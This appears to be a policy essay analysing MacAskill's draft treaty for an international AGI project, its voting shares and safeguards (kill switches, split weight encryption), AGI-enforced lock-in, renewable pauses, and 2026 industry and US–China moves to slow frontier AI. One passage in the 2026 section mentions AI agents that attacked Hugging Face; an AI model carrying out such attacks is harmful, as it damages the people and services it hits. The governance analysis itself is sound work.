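One government's ban achieves little if developers elsewhere can publish an equally capable model, so some proposals would put the most dangerous development under joint control. MacAskill has drafted a treaty for an interim international AGI project modelled on Intelsat. He has also suggested that the leading country pause AI development for a month and then decide whether to extend it. Since then, the heads of the largest AI companies have called for slower development.

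### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill calls his draft proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important in making chips. Other countries could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

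Members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the organisation approved and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The organisation would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Non-member countries that refrained from such training would receive a share of the profits and access to some models. Any other country would lose all AI-related trade.

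MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling the result, but he gives the United States a majority because he doubts it would join otherwise.

| Holder | Share of the equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
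| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Major decisions include deploying a model, publishing its weights, choosing the company that builds it and amending the treaty. MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, but the treaty text in his appendix omits this condition.

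The treaty is explicitly an interim arrangement. Definitive arrangements are due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If AGI arrived in 2032, the members would have until 2037.

### What a 52% share could block

If all the equity carried votes, the other holders would have 48% between them, far short of two-thirds. The United States could therefore block any amendment, including one that reduced its own share. To pass a major decision, it would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders together hold 15, which would be just enough.

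However, shares bought by companies carry no votes, so each one they buy increases the American share of the votes that remain. The 10% reserved for countries in good standing may not count either. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board, and few countries, if any, would reach that level from the reserved equity alone. The American position therefore depends heavily on who buys the remaining shares:

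| Who votes | Equity with votes | US share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if countries buy the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| The same, without the reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Founders and the reserved 10%, if companies buy the 23% | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders alone | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases, the appendix would let the United States amend the treaty alone. The condition in MacAskill's summary would prevent this by requiring six of the nine founders to agree, but it would not weaken the American veto. The draft has no provisions like those in Intelsat's permanent agreement, which limited the United States to 40% of the votes and let a nearly united board overrule it.

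The United States might also control the timetable. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived, which would start the five-year period. The draft's list of major decisions does not include appointing that committee or changing the 10^27 threshold, so an American majority could apparently do both.

### A deadline with no default

The draft does not specify what happens if the deadline passes without an agreement. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its majority and could reject every proposal indefinitely. If the terms lapsed, every member could start training its own large models just when that might be most dangerous. The members would also have to settle who owned the project's AGI, with half of its computing power on American soil. A lapse would hurt everyone, but probably the United States least.

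Drafters could choose a safe default that the leader would dislike. For instance, the limits on outside training could continue while the American share of the votes fell to 40%. That would give the United States a reason to negotiate before the deadline. But it would also give its partners a reason to stall, and the United States might refuse to sign.

### A leader that may grow stronger

In 1964 the United States and Europe both expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Europe could accept poor terms at first and expect better ones later. A country that leads in AGI may instead see its lead grow, because it could use AGI to improve its technology, economy and armed forces.

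Suppose a joint project is worth 100, and each side receives what it could get alone plus half the gain from cooperating. When the treaty is signed, the leader could get 50 alone and its partners 10. Cooperation adds 40, so the leader receives 70 and the partners 30. Five years after AGI, the leader could get 90 alone and the partners only 2. Cooperation now adds 8, so the new terms give the leader 94 and the partners 6. If the amount the leader could get alone had instead fallen to 40 and the partners' had risen to 30, the partners would have received 45.

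A duty to renegotiate could therefore leave the weaker members worse off. They would do better to demand lasting protections at the start, while the leader still needs their help. Forethought lists several sources of leverage they might have then, such as offering money and skilled workers or threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. An AGI might later help the United States do without these, so this leverage would weaken as the deadline approached.

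One of the two technical safeguards MacAskill proposes against an American takeover of the project is to give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. The switches would let them stop the machines without giving them control of the AGI. However, the host country might disable the switches, and if any one founder could shut everything down, it could use that power to demand concessions.

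The other safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody can read them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. Six of the nine could do this with or without the United States. Encryption would protect the weights in storage, but the project would normally have to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controlled the data centre might then be able to copy them. MacAskill includes this safeguard only if it proves technically feasible.

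### Institutions that AGI could enforce

Missing this deadline might matter far more than missing Intelsat's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. Institutions have always relied on people to carry out their rules, and people eventually die or change their minds. An institution staffed by AGI could store an exact record of its goals and correct any copying errors.

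The AGI systems might still change as they learned. To guard against this, the institution could consult stored copies of the original, as in MacAskill's scenario of an enforced constitution. It could also put each case to many systems and follow the majority. If 11 systems each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the chance that most of them would misjudge it would be about 0.03%. But this check would fail if all the systems had acquired the same flaw in training, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

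Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a claim about what is feasible, not what is likely. They assume that researchers will learn how to give AI systems the intended goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. Their strongest claim also requires most of the world's economic and military powers to support the institution. They accept that almost nobody may want an institution that its makers could not later change.

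An institution could also be permanent in every respect except what certain people decide. Suppose the project trained an AGI to enforce the treaty, including its amendment rule. The members could still change the treaty by voting, but a country with a blocking share could keep that share indefinitely. The same methods could make an expiry date much harder to evade, because an AGI that enforced the 2045 deadline would continue to do so even if a government wanted to ignore it. So it would be important for the members to agree on the default and the voting shares before handing enforcement to an AGI.

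### Can a joint project contain the technology?

A joint project might also fail to keep AGI to itself. Involving more countries and sites creates more chances of theft. If the project ran its model in ten data centres, each with an independent 2% chance of a leak every year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% in one year and 64% over five years. A leak would end the monopoly, and the members could not restore it by voting.

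The project could lower this risk by keeping its membership small and requiring strict security from its contractors. Countries that shared in the profits would also have less reason to build or steal a model. But the treaty would not bind countries that stayed outside it, and the loss of AI-related trade might not deter a government that expected to build AGI itself. Falling compute requirements would make the limit on outside training harder to enforce.

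Some spread of the technology might be welcome, since it would prevent one group of countries from having all the power. MacAskill's proposal requires the monopoly to last only through the most dangerous period. But the members might have to negotiate their definitive arrangements after the monopoly had ended, when the project had much less to offer them.

### A pause of one month at a time

MacAskill's other proposal needs no new organisation. The leading country would pause frontier development for a month at the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress accelerates sharply. At the end of the month, the country's leaders could decide they needed another, and later perhaps several more.

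He thinks a one-month pause is far easier to obtain than the decades-long bans some people want, and a country could probably pause for that long without losing its lead. Its leaders would decide on each extension using up-to-date information and advice from better AI systems than exist now. He also suggests that a little reflection could show leaders how much more of it they need, so a government that would never have agreed to a long pause at the start might reach one through repeated extensions.

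How long such a pause lasts depends on how reliably governments renew it. If a one-month pause has a 90% chance of being renewed each time, the chance that it lasts a year is 0.9^11, or about 31%. For an even chance of lasting a year, each renewal would need a probability of about 94%. If each extension were twice as long as the last, the pause would run for 1, 2, 4 and then 8 months. It would then need only three renewals to last a year, and at 90% per renewal the chance of that would be about 73%.

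A reader posting as OscarD liked the idea but warned MacAskill that people who want fast progress would see it as a slippery slope towards a very long pause. Advertising that possibility could make it harder to win support for even a one-month pause, though OscarD did not recommend hiding it. Advocates could reassure opponents by offering a maximum total length, but they would then lose some of the freedom to keep reflecting for as long as necessary.

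The doubling schedule also illustrates Jacob Watts's worry that ever longer terms may themselves be a gradual move into lock-in. But Watts also pointed out that a ruler who wants to keep power has the same motive throughout, whereas people who pause to reflect may change their minds. There is therefore no equally clear reason to expect one pause to lead to a longer one, which will happen only if what people learn during the pause persuades them that they need more time.

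A country's lead also limits how long it can pause alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a six-month lead, six one-month pauses could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept working at the same speed. After that, extending the pause would probably depend on China pausing too.

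### The calls to slow down in 2026

The head of a leading AI company has since called for slower development, though not for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do enormous damage. He thought pausing had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He believed an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk, which implies that the option value of waiting has risen because there is now more to learn.

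*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November and proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators access like that of an employee. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI) summarises two further rules, which would limit the pace of development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

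This waiting period resembles MacAskill's renewable pause, but it would apply after every major advance and would allow safety research to continue. It would slow development most, proportionally, if self-improvement became very fast. Suppose a company's new model doubles its research speed, so that building the next model would take six months. If the company must work at the old speed for the first three months, it completes only a month and a half's worth of work in that time, and the next model takes seven and a half months. If the new model instead made research ten times faster, so that the next one would take only a month, the same wait would stretch that month to 3.7 months.

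Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by then, but that smaller-scale research has continued. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold.

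These steps leave the companies in charge of their own deadlines. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training was due to start or when it does start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei agrees that voluntary action is not enough and wants Congress to make the rules compulsory. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that Congress had passed no new law by the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

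### A standing halt

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Their bill would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An American law would not stop developers elsewhere, so a full halt would need an international agreement.

The main attraction of a standing halt is that development stays stopped if governments cannot agree, whereas under a one-month pause it resumes when the month ends. This default is safer if building a dangerous system is irreversible and waiting is not. Like a permanent non-proliferation treaty, a standing halt also gives rivals no end date to prepare for.

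But a halt could easily outlast its purpose. Suppose each year of waiting forgoes one unit of benefit, and a disaster would do 100 units of harm. Another year is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. Safety research might easily achieve that in the early years but not later. Governments that have to renew a pause must keep asking whether it is still worthwhile, but a standing halt doesn't require this unless it includes a review clause. If every member had to agree before development could resume, a country that expected to lose the race could also keep the halt in place forever.

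Amodei rejects a halt because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the first reason seems to assume China would not take part. It does not count against a halt that includes China, and Amodei has not said clearly whether he would support one. His other two reasons would still apply, but thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident that companies can build AI safely.

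### Regulation without a central project

Governments could also leave AGI to private companies and regulate them, as Amodei proposes. MacAskill takes this alternative seriously. Forethought lists its main advantages over an international project as more innovation and less risk that someone abuses concentrated power. However, MacAskill expects more racing between companies and weaker protection against theft. He leans towards the international project but is not confident.

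Having several developers helps keep choices open. If a government finds one company's methods unsafe, another company may offer a workable alternative, whereas a monopoly project might have no replacement by its first review. The disadvantage is that a government has to stop all of the companies to stop development. According to Business Standard, OpenAI wants common standards partly so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose ground to faster rivals.

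Regulation could also entrench the companies it is meant to control. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which answers much of this objection. Joining them would still be expensive for a new company, so the rules could reduce the number of alternatives over time.

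### Washington and Beijing

An international pause or halt would need at least the United States and China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to create the channel after President Trump met President Xi in September 2026. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's aims before the next summit as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways of testing advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents.

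Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. An unwritten understanding has no expiry date, review or agreed way to tell whether either side is keeping it.

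The two countries also remain rivals. Three days before the summit, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Even so, a channel for reporting incidents could make a later pause easier to agree on, since each government could ask the other what had gone wrong. Verifying that the other side had stopped training would take much more, including data centre inspections, which neither government has yet offered.
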